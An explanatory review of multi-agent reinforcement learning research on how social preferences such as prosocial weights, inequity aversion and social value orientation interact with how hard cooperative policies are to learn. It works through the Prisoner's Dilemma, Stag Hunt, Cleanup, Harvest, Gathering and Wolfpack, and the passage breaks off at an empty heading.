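# How social preferences and the difficulty of learning a policy together shape cooperation among reinforcement learning agents

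## What social preferences and policy learnability mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and comes to favour the actions that earned more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Agents that pursue only their own reward often overuse shared resources or leave each other the work that brings them no reward, so they all earn less than they could have.

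Designers can counter this by building in a social preference, an extra term that ties what an agent tries to maximise to the rewards of the others. The agent may gain when others gain, or lose when rewards are unequal. Behavioural economists and social psychologists developed such preferences to describe people, who choose less selfishly in laboratory games than classical theory predicts. In a learning agent, the same term may also affect what it learns. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built agents that dislike unequal rewards and traced their cooperation to "a profitable interaction with policy learnability". A policy is an agent's learned rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Its learnability is how readily a given learning algorithm finds and keeps it, which is separate from how much reward the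 policy earns once learned.

### A dilemma in one move

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small model of the problem. Two players each choose once, at the same time, to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores one point more by defecting whatever its partner does, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), the source of these payoffs, distinguishes two motives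 for defecting. They are greed, the wish to exploit a cooperator (4 instead of 3), and fear, the wish to avoid being exploited (1 instead of 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both motives, while other dilemmas involve only one.

In this game a player who has decided to cooperate has nothing left to learn. The decision is the whole task.

### When cooperation is a policy

Leibo and colleagues argued that real dilemmas rarely fit a payoff matrix. Cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, and people have to attempt it with only partial information. It is also a property of an agent's whole policy rather than of any single step to the left or right. They therefore proposed the sequential social dilemma, a multi-step game in which each agent is tempted to defect, but defecting policies leave the group worse off. Hughes and colleagues call the dilemma intertemporal when defection benefits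 the agent first and harms the group later.

The formal setting is a Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, which each agent observes, often only through a small window around its own position. All agents act at once, and their joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward each agent receives. Each agent tries to maximise its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the default that Leibo and colleagues used, a reward 200 steps away counts for about 13 per cent as much as the same reward now.

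Most of the agents in this literature are independent learners, meaning that each learns from its own experience and treats the other learners as part of its environment. This keeps the method simple but makes the environment non-stationary, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) list among the basic difficulties of the field in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. Every time one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others, so an action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later, even though the rules of the game are the same.

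Hughes and colleagues, like most who followed them, train their agents with a policy gradient method. The agent plays for a while and records what happened. The method then weights each action by how much better things went afterwards than expected, as Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose explain in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026). Actions that led to better results than expected become more likely in similar situations, and the rest become less likely. The expectation comes from a second learned function, the critic, which estimates future reward from the present situation. The algorithm adjusts the probabilities of individual moves and never compares "cooperate" with "defect", so the rewards of a cooperative policy don't affect learning until the agent has happened on enough of that policy for them to appear.

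Exploration is the random variation through which an agent tries moves it does not yet favour. It can fail even with a single agent. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a lone agent on a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. To tune their algorithm, they had to cap the pollution so that any cleaning would produce some apples. Without the cap, the agent would have had to clean for many steps in a row by chance before any apples grew. Exploration is harder with several agents, because a useful trial may require more than one of them to try the right action at the same time.

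Another difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action, or which agent, caused a reward. Assigning credit over time is a familiar problem in single-agent learning. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of a soccer player who receives credit only when someone scores and must spread it over a long sequence of earlier moves. Assigning credit across agents becomes a problem when rewards depend on a group. If five agents all receive the team's total reward, an agent that stood idle gets the same signal as a teammate that did something useful. Du and colleagues describe how some agents then learn to do nothing, which is known as the lazy agent problem.

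### Three formulas

The simplest social preference is a prosocial weight, w. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the utility of agent i with partner j as

Uᵢ = (1 − w) rᵢ + w rⱼ

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two agents' rewards. (They write the weight as α, a letter that the next formula needs for something else.) At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it values both rewards equally, and at 1 it ignores its own. In larger groups the average reward of the others usually takes the place of rⱼ.

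Inequity aversion responds to differences between rewards. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999, and Hughes and colleagues carried it over to learning agents. With N agents,

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over all the other agents. The coefficient α sets the penalty for earning less than others, disadvantageous inequity aversion, loosely "envy". The coefficient β sets the penalty for earning more, advantageous inequity aversion, loosely "guilt". An agent with these preferences places no value on the others' reward as such. Two agents with 1 each pay no penalty, and neither do two agents with 3 each. In a multi-step game the agents' rewards rarely arrive on the same step, so Hughes and colleagues compare reward traces, fading running sums of each agent's recent rewards.

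Social Value Orientation, or SVO, comes from psychology. In the account given by *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), it describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others, with types such as the competitive, who want to widen their lead, the prosocial, who want the total to be large, and the altruistic, who want the other person to do well. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an angle. The observed reward angle is θ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ), where r̄ is the average reward of the other agents. It is 0° when the agent takes everything, 45° when it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° when the others take everything. The agent has a target angle θ* and pays for missing it:

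Uᵢ = rᵢ − k × |θ* − θ|

with k as the strength of the preference. Other papers use the name for a different formula. Mohamed and colleagues add to the agent's reward a term proportional to cos φ × own + sin φ × others' average. That term alone ranks outcomes exactly as a prosocial weight does, with tan φ = w/(1 − w), so that 45° corresponds to w = 0.5. The two versions of SVO can recommend different things at the same angle, as the Prisoner's Dilemma makes plain.

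A designer also has to decide where the preference enters the algorithm. Designers usually add it to the reward, so the critic learns to predict the altered reward. Mohamed and colleagues also try adding it directly to the number that weights each action in the policy update, leaving the reward and the critic unchanged. A term added there changes the expected update only if it varies with the agent's action.

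### The dilemma with preferences added

Psychologists who study interdependence distinguish the "given" payoff matrix, which the rules of the game lay down, from the "effective" one, which holds the outcomes as the player values them. McKee and colleagues take this as the model for what a social preference does to an agent. For the Prisoner's Dilemma the effective payoffs are easy to write out:

| Own choice, partner's choice | Given payoff | w = 0.5 | α = β = 0.5 |
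|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the prosocial weight w exceeds 0.25, cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 4(1 − w). Against a defector, cooperating gives 4w and defecting gives 1. In both cases, the two choices give the same payoff at w = 0.25. Above that weight there is no longer a dilemma, so an agent that learns at all competently should end up cooperating.

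Guilt, by contrast, can make mutual cooperation stable. Defecting against a cooperator now gives 4 − 4β, which falls below the 3 from mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.25. Against a defector, an agent gets −4α by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Guilt doesn't change this comparison, because a cooperating agent earns less than its opponent, and envy makes cooperating worse. Mutual defection therefore also remains stable, so the payoffs alone no longer determine which outcome the agents reach.

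What settles it is the course of learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer analyse games with two such equilibria by letting each agent hold a belief p, the probability that its partner will cooperate, and choose the better reply to it. With guilt and envy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is the better reply when

p > (1 + 4α) / (4α + 4β)

If both agents start above the threshold, each sees the other cooperate, becomes more confident that the other will do so again, and keeps cooperating. They move toward mutual defection if both start below it. The starting points that lead to a given outcome make up its basin of attraction. At β = 0.5 and α = 0 (no envy), the threshold is 0.5. Raising α to 0.5 moves the threshold to 0.75 but doesn't change which outcomes are stable.

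Depending on the formula, SVO can make cooperation the better choice against any partner or only against one who cooperates. In the version of McKee and colleagues, mutual defection meets a 45° target exactly, because payoffs of 1 and 1 form the same angle as 3 and 3. As with inequity aversion, a large enough strength k (above 4/π, or about 1.27, with angles in radians) then makes mutual cooperation stable but leaves mutual defection stable too. With a 90° target, the same k makes cooperation the better choice whether the partner cooperates or defects. In the cosine-and-sine version, any angle above about 18° does this by itself.

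A social preference can have two effects. It can change incentives, meaning which outcomes are stable for agents that have learned the game thoroughly. It can also change learnability, meaning which of those outcomes agents actually reach by learning, and whether they do so within the training run. In a one-shot game, learnability depends on little more than the agents' starting beliefs. In a game of a thousand steps, it also depends on exploration and both kinds of credit assignment, so a preference too weak to matter in the matrix game may still give the learner a reward when it would otherwise have none. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A β of 0.05 would have no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, but the one-shot thresholds do not apply to their game because the penalty is imposed at every step and calculated from running sums.

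### Cleanup and Commons Harvest

Two grid games recur in most of the experiments. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, meaning that an individual must give up some reward to provide something everyone shares. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard, but apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. In the version of Hughes and colleagues, five agents play, each seeing a 15 × 15 window around itself. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40 per cent of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at saturation. Each episode starts with the river past that point, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. The cleaning beam has a short range, so the cleaner must leave the orchard while others stay and eat. Agents also carry a fining beam, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from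 the target's.

Commons Harvest, which the 2018 paper calls Harvest, is a commons dilemma, in which private benefit tempts each individual to deplete what all of them share. Apples are there from the start, and each again gives a reward of 1, but an empty spot can regrow an apple only if there are others within two squares. With one apple nearby, the chance of regrowth is 0.005 per step, so it takes about 200 steps on average. The chance rises to 0.02 with two apples nearby and 0.05 with three or more, which cuts the average wait to about 20 steps. Cooperating here instead means leaving an apple on the tree even though a rival may be walking towards it. The agents have the same fining beam.

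Research groups use different maps, numbers of players and growth rates, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Researchers still use both games. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) added hidden rules to each and tested eight large language models on the modified games. Every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest version.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

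A payoff matrix for five or seven players is unwieldy, so Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate. For each number, one line shows what a player earns by cooperating, and a second line shows what the same player earns by defecting.

For the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperator's line runs from 0 to 3 and the defector's line from 1 to 4. The game is a dilemma if everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect, a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors, and the defector's line is above the cooperator's at the left end (fear), the right end (greed), or both. At any point on the diagram, selfish players have a reason to switch to the strategy with the higher line. A β of 0.5 lowers the right end of the defector's line from 4 to 2, so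 the lines cross and both ends of the diagram are stable.

Nobody can calculate these lines for a grid game, so researchers measure them by playing policies against each other. This requires some policies that cooperate and some that defect. Hughes and colleagues produced them by altering the game. In Cleanup they removed some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on individual reward, then averaged the results over 30 episodes. In its Cleanup diagram, the motive to defect is greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough others are cleaning, an agent earns more reward by staying in the orchard. In the open version of Commons Harvest, the motive is fear. A single defector can do severe damage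 by eating the last apple in a patch, but an agent whose companions all cooperate does better by cooperating too.

Willis and colleagues drew the same kind of diagram for Commons Harvest with seven agents, but found that defecting earned more reward however many others cooperated. Their map, training and policies all differed from those of Guo and colleagues. A Schelling diagram describes only the particular cooperators and defectors used to make it, so a greedier defector or a more skilful cooperator would move the lines. It also doesn't show how hard each policy was to learn, although Leibo and colleagues found that cooperation can be harder to learn than defection in one game and easier in another.

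### Telling the two effects apart

If agents with a social preference cooperate where agents without one fail to, we can't tell from that result alone which of the two effects was responsible. An experiment has to hold one effect constant to separate them.

Agents can fail to cooperate solely because cooperation is hard to learn, as happened in a game called Externality Mushrooms. Five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give a reward of 1 to whoever eats them, and green ones, which give 2, split among everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. Willis and colleagues found that picking green is the better strategy even for a purely selfish agent, since more green mushrooms then grow and everyone benefits when the others eat them. Yet agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, picked red almost exclusively, because the reward from green came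 too many steps later for them to connect it with the choice. They learned to value green only when the researchers started with one player and added the rest gradually.

Another approach is to add a reward that provably leaves incentives alone. Lu and colleagues studied potential-based shaping, in which each agent receives an extra reward on every move from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

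Here Φ is any function that scores states and is zero at the end of the game. Over an episode, the discounted extra rewards cancel one another, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. Lu and colleagues proved that the altered game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. They also proved that for an extra reward of any other form, there is some game whose equilibria it may change. In Cleanup, Φ could score how clean the river is, so that an agent would receive an extra reward as soon as it cleaned and lose it as the dirt returned. If agents with this extra reward cooperated and agents without it did not, the cause would have to be a difference in learning. The theorem does not guarantee better performance, and *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that this kind of shaping can push performance in any direction, depending on the scenario and the choice of Φ.

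A social preference is generally not of this form, so it can alter both things at once. One way to test its effect is to keep the preference but change its timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for inequity, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the benefit came from the penalty's effect on learning, since a delayed penalty still lowers the return from defection, although discounting shrinks the penalty somewhat.

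Whether agents learn to cooperate can also depend on where learning starts. Willis and colleagues had agents give one another a fixed share of their rewards, which works like a prosocial weight. They introduced this sharing to groups that had already settled into selfish play and to agents that had only ever played alone. In Commons Harvest, a share slightly too small to restore full cooperation in the selfish groups was enough for those that had only played alone, though they reached cooperation more slowly than with a larger share. This suggests that selfish play was still stable at that level of sharing, as mutual defection is under guilt in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the selfish groups may simply have needed more training, and Willis and colleagues say that longer runs could shift their estimates.

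## Gathering and Wolfpack: when cooperation is the harder skill to learn

In the first experiments on sequential social dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents, each to maximise only its own reward. They varied first the game and then the agents, and recorded how much the agents cooperated. They wanted to see what social behaviour a given learning rule produces, not to design better-behaved agents. Their results are a necessary baseline for later claims about social preferences because they show how much cooperation can change when agents have no such preferences.

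### The two games

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a small map. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and reappears after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the map for a set time. Firing earns nothing and a hit takes no reward from the target, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. Leibo and colleagues therefore treated frequent firing as defection. They measured it by the beam-use rate, which is the number of beam actions divided by the time both players spent on the map.

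In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, that wolf receives a reward of r_lone if the other is outside a set distance, the capture radius. If the other is within the radius, each wolf receives the larger reward r_team, which reflects the idea that two wolves can better protect the carcass from scavengers. The measure of cooperation is the average number of wolves per capture, from 1 (always alone) to 2 (always together).

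Beam use indicates defection only in a game like Gathering. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), a follow-up with twelve players, used a map where apples regrow much as they do in Commons Harvest. Tagging reduced the number of agents harvesting at once, which helped the apples last. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often took every apple before the episode ended.

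The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack were deep Q-networks, a different design from the policy gradient agents of most later papers. A Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted return from taking action a when the agent sees s. If the agent then receives reward r and sees s′, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Each agent saw a coloured window of 16 × 21 squares and chose among eight actions. It took the action with the highest estimated value, except for a fraction of random moves, which fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training. Its network, small by today's standards, had two hidden layers of 32 units. The agent learned from steps drawn at random from its recent experience.

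Changing the games had the effects one would expect from their payoffs. After 40 million steps of training, Gathering agents fired their beams most where apples were scarce and a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early and mostly lasted, and where firing changed later, it nearly always increased. In Wolfpack, a larger group reward or a wider capture radius led to more joint captures. The wolves either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

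### Extracting a payoff matrix

To compare these games with the Prisoner's Dilemma, Leibo and colleagues had to reduce thousands of moves to a single choice between cooperating and defecting. They did this with an empirical payoff matrix, whose entries come from play between trained policies.

For Gathering, the cooperating policies came from training with plentiful apples and short removals from play, and the defecting policies came from training with scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from training with a wide capture radius and a large reward for group captures, and the defectors came from the opposite settings. Policies drawn at random then played each other for an episode, and their rewards went into the cell of a two-by-two table that matched their types. Repeated matches filled in the table until the average rewards settled.

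The four averages are R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector and T for defecting against a cooperator. Leibo and colleagues call the game a dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The third condition rules out games in which players would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating.

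Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove a rival and take every apple. Fear came from the risk of being peaceful against an aggressive player. Two aggressive players tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, as well as Chicken, which has greed without fear, and Stag Hunt, which has fear without greed, at other settings.

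Like a Schelling diagram, the matrix doesn't show whether an agent would ever learn these policies in the game under study. A peaceful Gathering policy in the matrix was trained where apples were plentiful, and the researchers then placed it where apples were scarce. They left out policies whose aggression fell between the two thresholds.

The empirical matrix has stayed in use longer than the agents it was first used with, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still defines a sequential social dilemma through it. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), Wang, Hao and colleagues produced the policies by altering the agents' rewards rather than the environment, because altering the environment requires a thorough understanding of it and access to its code. Their Gathering defectors learned from their own reward alone, while their cooperators added half of the other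 player's reward to their own, which is equivalent to a prosocial weight of w = 1/3. When these policies played each other, their payoffs again formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Three changes to the agents

In their third experiment, Leibo and colleagues varied the learners' discount factor, which stood in for a person's concern for future consequences, and their network size, which stood in for a person's cognitive capacity.

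Agents with a higher discount factor defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because firing earns nothing immediately, and the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. An apple 20 steps away is worth 0.82 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 at γ = 0.9, so a short-sighted agent has little reason to learn to aim. Where apples were very plentiful, even far-sighted agents stayed peaceful, because one player could not eat them fast enough to benefit from being alone.

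This reverses the usual result for repeated games. Suppose two players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If each responds to a defection by defecting forever, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so cooperation is stable when γ is at least 1/3. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) likewise finds that reinforcement learning can steer self-interested agents towards cooperation when they value the future enough.

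Memory may account for the difference. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a policy without memory can sustain only the equilibrium of the one-shot game, but a single bit of memory can sustain cooperation. The Gathering agents acted only on their current view, so they had little means of retaliating for an earlier attack. Giving future rewards more weight therefore mainly made attacking more attractive.

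Enlarging the experience store from 100,000 to a million steps had the opposite effect, reducing defection in both games. Leibo and colleagues reason that a larger store gives an agent more experience of the other's policy, which in Gathering helps with dodging the beam more than with aiming it, and in Wolfpack helps the wolves learn to hunt together. But the change increased the age of the stored experience as well as the amount. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the larger store covers about 1,000 episodes instead of 100, including some from when the other agent behaved differently. Wang and colleagues warn that such obsolete experience can confuse independent learners.

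Only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) add in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a short account for general readers, that these agents were more aggressive in Gathering at every level of scarcity.

Leibo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the skills each policy requires. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while paying little attention to its rival, but to defect it must hit its rival as it moves. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore the other wolf, while a cooperative one has to adjust its movements to its partner's. Defection therefore takes more coordination in Gathering, while cooperation takes more in Wolfpack, and in both games agents with larger networks used the more demanding policy more often. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the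 best cooperation in Gathering would also take some coordination, to keep both players from walking to the same apple.

If we knew only that both games contained Prisoner's Dilemmas, we would expect a change in the learner to either raise cooperation in both or lower it in both.

### Does network size measure difficulty?

The reversal is good evidence that a general tendency doesn't explain the effect of network size. If larger networks simply made agents more selfish, or better at getting along, cooperation would have moved in the same direction in both games. The coordination account predicts both directions from a plain description of the tasks.

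The evidence still comes from comparing just two network sizes, and size is an indirect measure of difficulty. A small network may be unable to represent a good aiming policy, or it may be able to represent one but rarely find it. Only the second is a problem of learning rather than capacity. Two games of the same class can also have different payoffs. A defector can gain much more in one Prisoner's Dilemma than in another, so a fair comparison would use settings with matching payoffs.

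Skill also changes the payoffs. An agent that aims well gets more reward from firing than one that aims badly, so a larger network may defect more because it gets more reward from defecting. In the twelve-player follow-up, the effect of one player switching from tagging to not tagging changed during training. After 500 episodes, the switch lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000 episodes, with more than five non-taggers present, it raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers. Willis and colleagues later pretrained their agents in the necessary skills, partly to keep such effects out of their estimates.

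The explanation is therefore plausible, and I know of no rival that fits both games as well, but the experiment does not isolate it.

### What a direct measure would look like

A direct test would train each skill separately and measure how long it takes to learn. In Wolfpack, a learner could be rewarded only for joint captures while playing with a fixed partner that already hunts cooperatively. The experimenter would count the steps until the learner reached, say, 90 per cent of the best known capture rate, then repeat the test with a reward only for lone captures. In Gathering, one learner would be rewarded only for hits and another only for apples. Because each learner is rewarded for only one thing, a difference in time could not come from a conflict of incentives. The definition of learnability also includes keeping a policy, so a second stage would restore the normal rewards, let the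 partner learn too, and record how often the learner kept the skill.

*Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the quantity needed for such a test, called empirical sample complexity. This is the number of interactions an algorithm needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and it is infinite if the algorithm never reaches that level. A comparison of cooperation and defection should report results at several levels, because one algorithm may reach a modest score before another does but never reach a high one.

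Researchers would prefer to predict how hard a policy is to learn without training agents, but recent attempts have gone badly. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) found that measures theorists use for small problems were poor predictors of how well deep Q-networks perform. These measures included the number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect and how much an agent loses by a wrong action. The form of the agent's observations often mattered more, and the same problem could be far harder when presented as an image than as a short list of numbers. This finding is directly relevant to Gathering and Wolfpack, whose agents learned from images.

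Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tried a different shortcut for measuring task difficulty. They ran 10,000 untrained networks with random weights on simulated robot arms and calculated how strongly the weights determined the score, since a strong link is supposed to mean an easy task. The measure wrongly rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. A related measure wrongly rated a task as easier when the arm was rewarded only for reaching the target than when the reward rose steadily on the way there.

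*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses the word "learnability" differently, to mean p(1 − p), where p is an agent's success rate on a task. This value peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, and is 0.09 both for a task it nearly always fails (p = 0.1) and for one it has nearly mastered (p = 0.9). It helps a teacher choose the next exercise, but doesn't show which of two skills took longer to learn.

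Other recent experiments change how agents learn but keep the game's payoffs the same. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) had 900 agents share one Q-network and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. As exploration increased, cooperation collapsed, and the network's internal representations of cooperative and defecting behaviour became harder to tell apart. Splitting the population among ten networks reduced the loss of cooperation. Cooperating took a single action in this game, so the difficulty was in learning when to cooperate rather than in carrying it out.

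In Zhang and Zhao (2026), *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, each agent is fixed as either a cooperator, which produces a resource, or a defector, which only consumes it. Both types learn where to move. Total welfare was about 2,199 when everyone moved at random and 1,977 when both types learned at the same rate. It fell to 1,599 when the defectors learned at a quarter of the cooperators' rate, mostly because agents crowded together. Learning speed can change a group's total welfare even when the agents' motives and types stay the same.

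Sample complexity is the best available candidate for a direct measure of how hard a policy is to learn. None of these studies uses it to compare the cooperative and defecting policies of a single game, so the 2017 explanation has still not been tested this way.

### The same preference in two games

If cooperation is easy to learn in one game and hard to learn in another, a social preference has to do different things in each game to produce cooperation. A rough calculation shows how they differ.

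Suppose ten apples appear in Gathering over some period, and one player could collect them all. If both players are peaceful, they get five each, an outcome worth 5 to an agent with any prosocial weight w. An aggressor removes its rival but leaves c apples uncollected while it aims, so firing is worth (1 − w)(10 − c). A good shot with c = 1 therefore does better by firing only if w is below 0.44, and a poor shot with c = 4 only if w is below 0.17.

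An agent with w = 0.4 has a social preference slightly too weak to stop it from firing once it can shoot well. But firing is not worthwhile until c falls below about 1.7, and a beginner misses far too often to reach that level. The weight could therefore keep an unskilled agent peaceful indefinitely, because the agent may never practise enough to discover that aggression would be worthwhile.

In Wolfpack, suppose a lone capture gives a wolf a reward of 1 and a joint capture gives each wolf 2. A wolf beside the prey can catch it now or wait for its partner, who arrives in time with probability q. If the partner doesn't, the prey escapes. For a wolf with a social preference of strength w, catching the prey now is worth 1 − w and waiting is worth 2q, so waiting is better when q > (1 − w)/2. A selfish wolf needs q above 0.5, while a wolf with w = 0.5 needs q above only 0.25. The preference widens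 the basin of attraction of cooperation by making less reliable partners worth waiting for, but it doesn't make any partner more likely to arrive in time, so two untrained wolves with q near zero will still hunt alone.

So the same weight should be more effective in Gathering, where it only has to keep agents on the policy they learn first, than in Wolfpack, where it has to get them to abandon that policy. This prediction is untested. Leibo and colleagues used only selfish agents, while Wang and colleagues trained agents with a prosocial weight in Gathering but not in Wolfpack, and did not measure how quickly the agents learned. A preference could help the wolves more if it rewarded some step towards a joint hunt, such as moving closer to the partner. A prosocial weight cannot reward such a step, because neither wolf receives any reward until one of them catches the prey.

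## Stag Hunt games: how caring about a partner changes where learning ends

A Stag Hunt is a dilemma with fear but no greed. An agent gains nothing by exploiting a cooperator, but it does badly if it cooperates alone. Mutual cooperation is already stable for selfish agents, so a social preference only has to change which stable outcome they reach. In 2017, Peysakhovich and Lerer studied whether a designer who controls only one of the agents in these games could raise that agent's own reward by making it care about its partner's.

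### Two stable outcomes and a threshold

Two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. If both hunt, each gets 2. A forager gets 1 whatever the other player does. A player who hunts alone gets g, which is below 1 and usually negative because the stag gores the player. A player who switched alone would drop from 2 to 1 if both were hunting, and from 1 to g if both were foraging, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Both players get more from hunting together than from foraging, but a player who hunts risks getting g if the other forages.

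As before, each player holds a belief p about its partner, now the probability that it will hunt, and revises it from round to round. Hunting is worth 2p + (1 − p)g on average and foraging is worth 1, so a selfish agent hunts when

p > (1 − g) / (2 − g)

The threshold is 0.5 when g, the payoff for hunting alone, is 0. It rises to 0.75 when g = −2 and about 0.92 when g = −10. Two agents that start above the threshold end up hunting, and two that start below it end up foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on which crosses it first. The value of g largely determines which equilibrium the agents reach, even though neither receives g in either equilibrium.

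### Why a prosocial weight lowers the threshold

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two results for every two-player Stag Hunt whose payoffs satisfy h > c ≥ m > g, where h is the payoff for hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts, m for foraging together and g for hunting alone. First, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either player's prosocial weight w rises. Second, there is a weight, at most 1, that makes joint hunting the only outcome where learning can settle, even if only one player has that weight.

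The proof rests on what happens when the players choose differently. If they make the same choice, they receive the same payoff, and w changes nothing. A prosocial agent that hunts alone, however, counts its partner's c as well as its own g, which raises the value of hunting alone by w(c − g). If it forages while its partner hunts, it counts the partner's injury, which lowers the value of foraging by the same amount. Hunting therefore gains w(c − g) on foraging whatever the partner does, and the agent hunts when

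p > [(m − g) − w(c − g)] / [(h − c) + (m − g)]

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (1 − w)(1 − g)/(2 − g), so a weight of 0.5 halves the threshold. For example, if g = −2, a prosocial agent with w = 0.5 values both mismatched outcomes at −0.5, the average of 1 and −2. Hunting is then worth 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and foraging is worth −0.5p + (1 − p), which are equal at p = 0.375. For a selfish agent, they are equal at p = 0.75.

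Joint foraging is still stable at w = 0.5, because an agent sure that its partner will forage does better by foraging too. The preference changes which starting points lead to each outcome without changing which outcomes are stable. For hunting to be the better choice whatever the agent expects its partner to do, w must reach (m − g)/(c − g). This threshold is 1 here, so the agent would have to ignore its own reward entirely. The threshold can be lower in games where a forager benefits from its partner's hunting. For example, it is 0.5 when h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −1.

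To calculate how much one prosocial agent can change the outcome, suppose g = −2 and each agent's starting belief is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Agents with w = 0.5 | Both start above their thresholds and end up hunting | Both start below and end up foraging | One starts above, one below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both | 39% | 14% | 47% |

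Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points that are sure to end in foraging. Most starting points can then lead to either outcome, usually because the prosocial agent hunts while its selfish partner still forages. They end up hunting together only if the partner learns to hunt before the prosocial agent gives up hunting, so the benefit depends on how quickly each agent learns.

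Peysakhovich and Lerer extended the result to symmetric games with more than two strategies in which every pair of strategies forms a Stag Hunt. Both players in these games rank the equilibria in the same order, so an agent that moves towards a better one gives its partner a reason to follow.

### Guilt and envy by the same method

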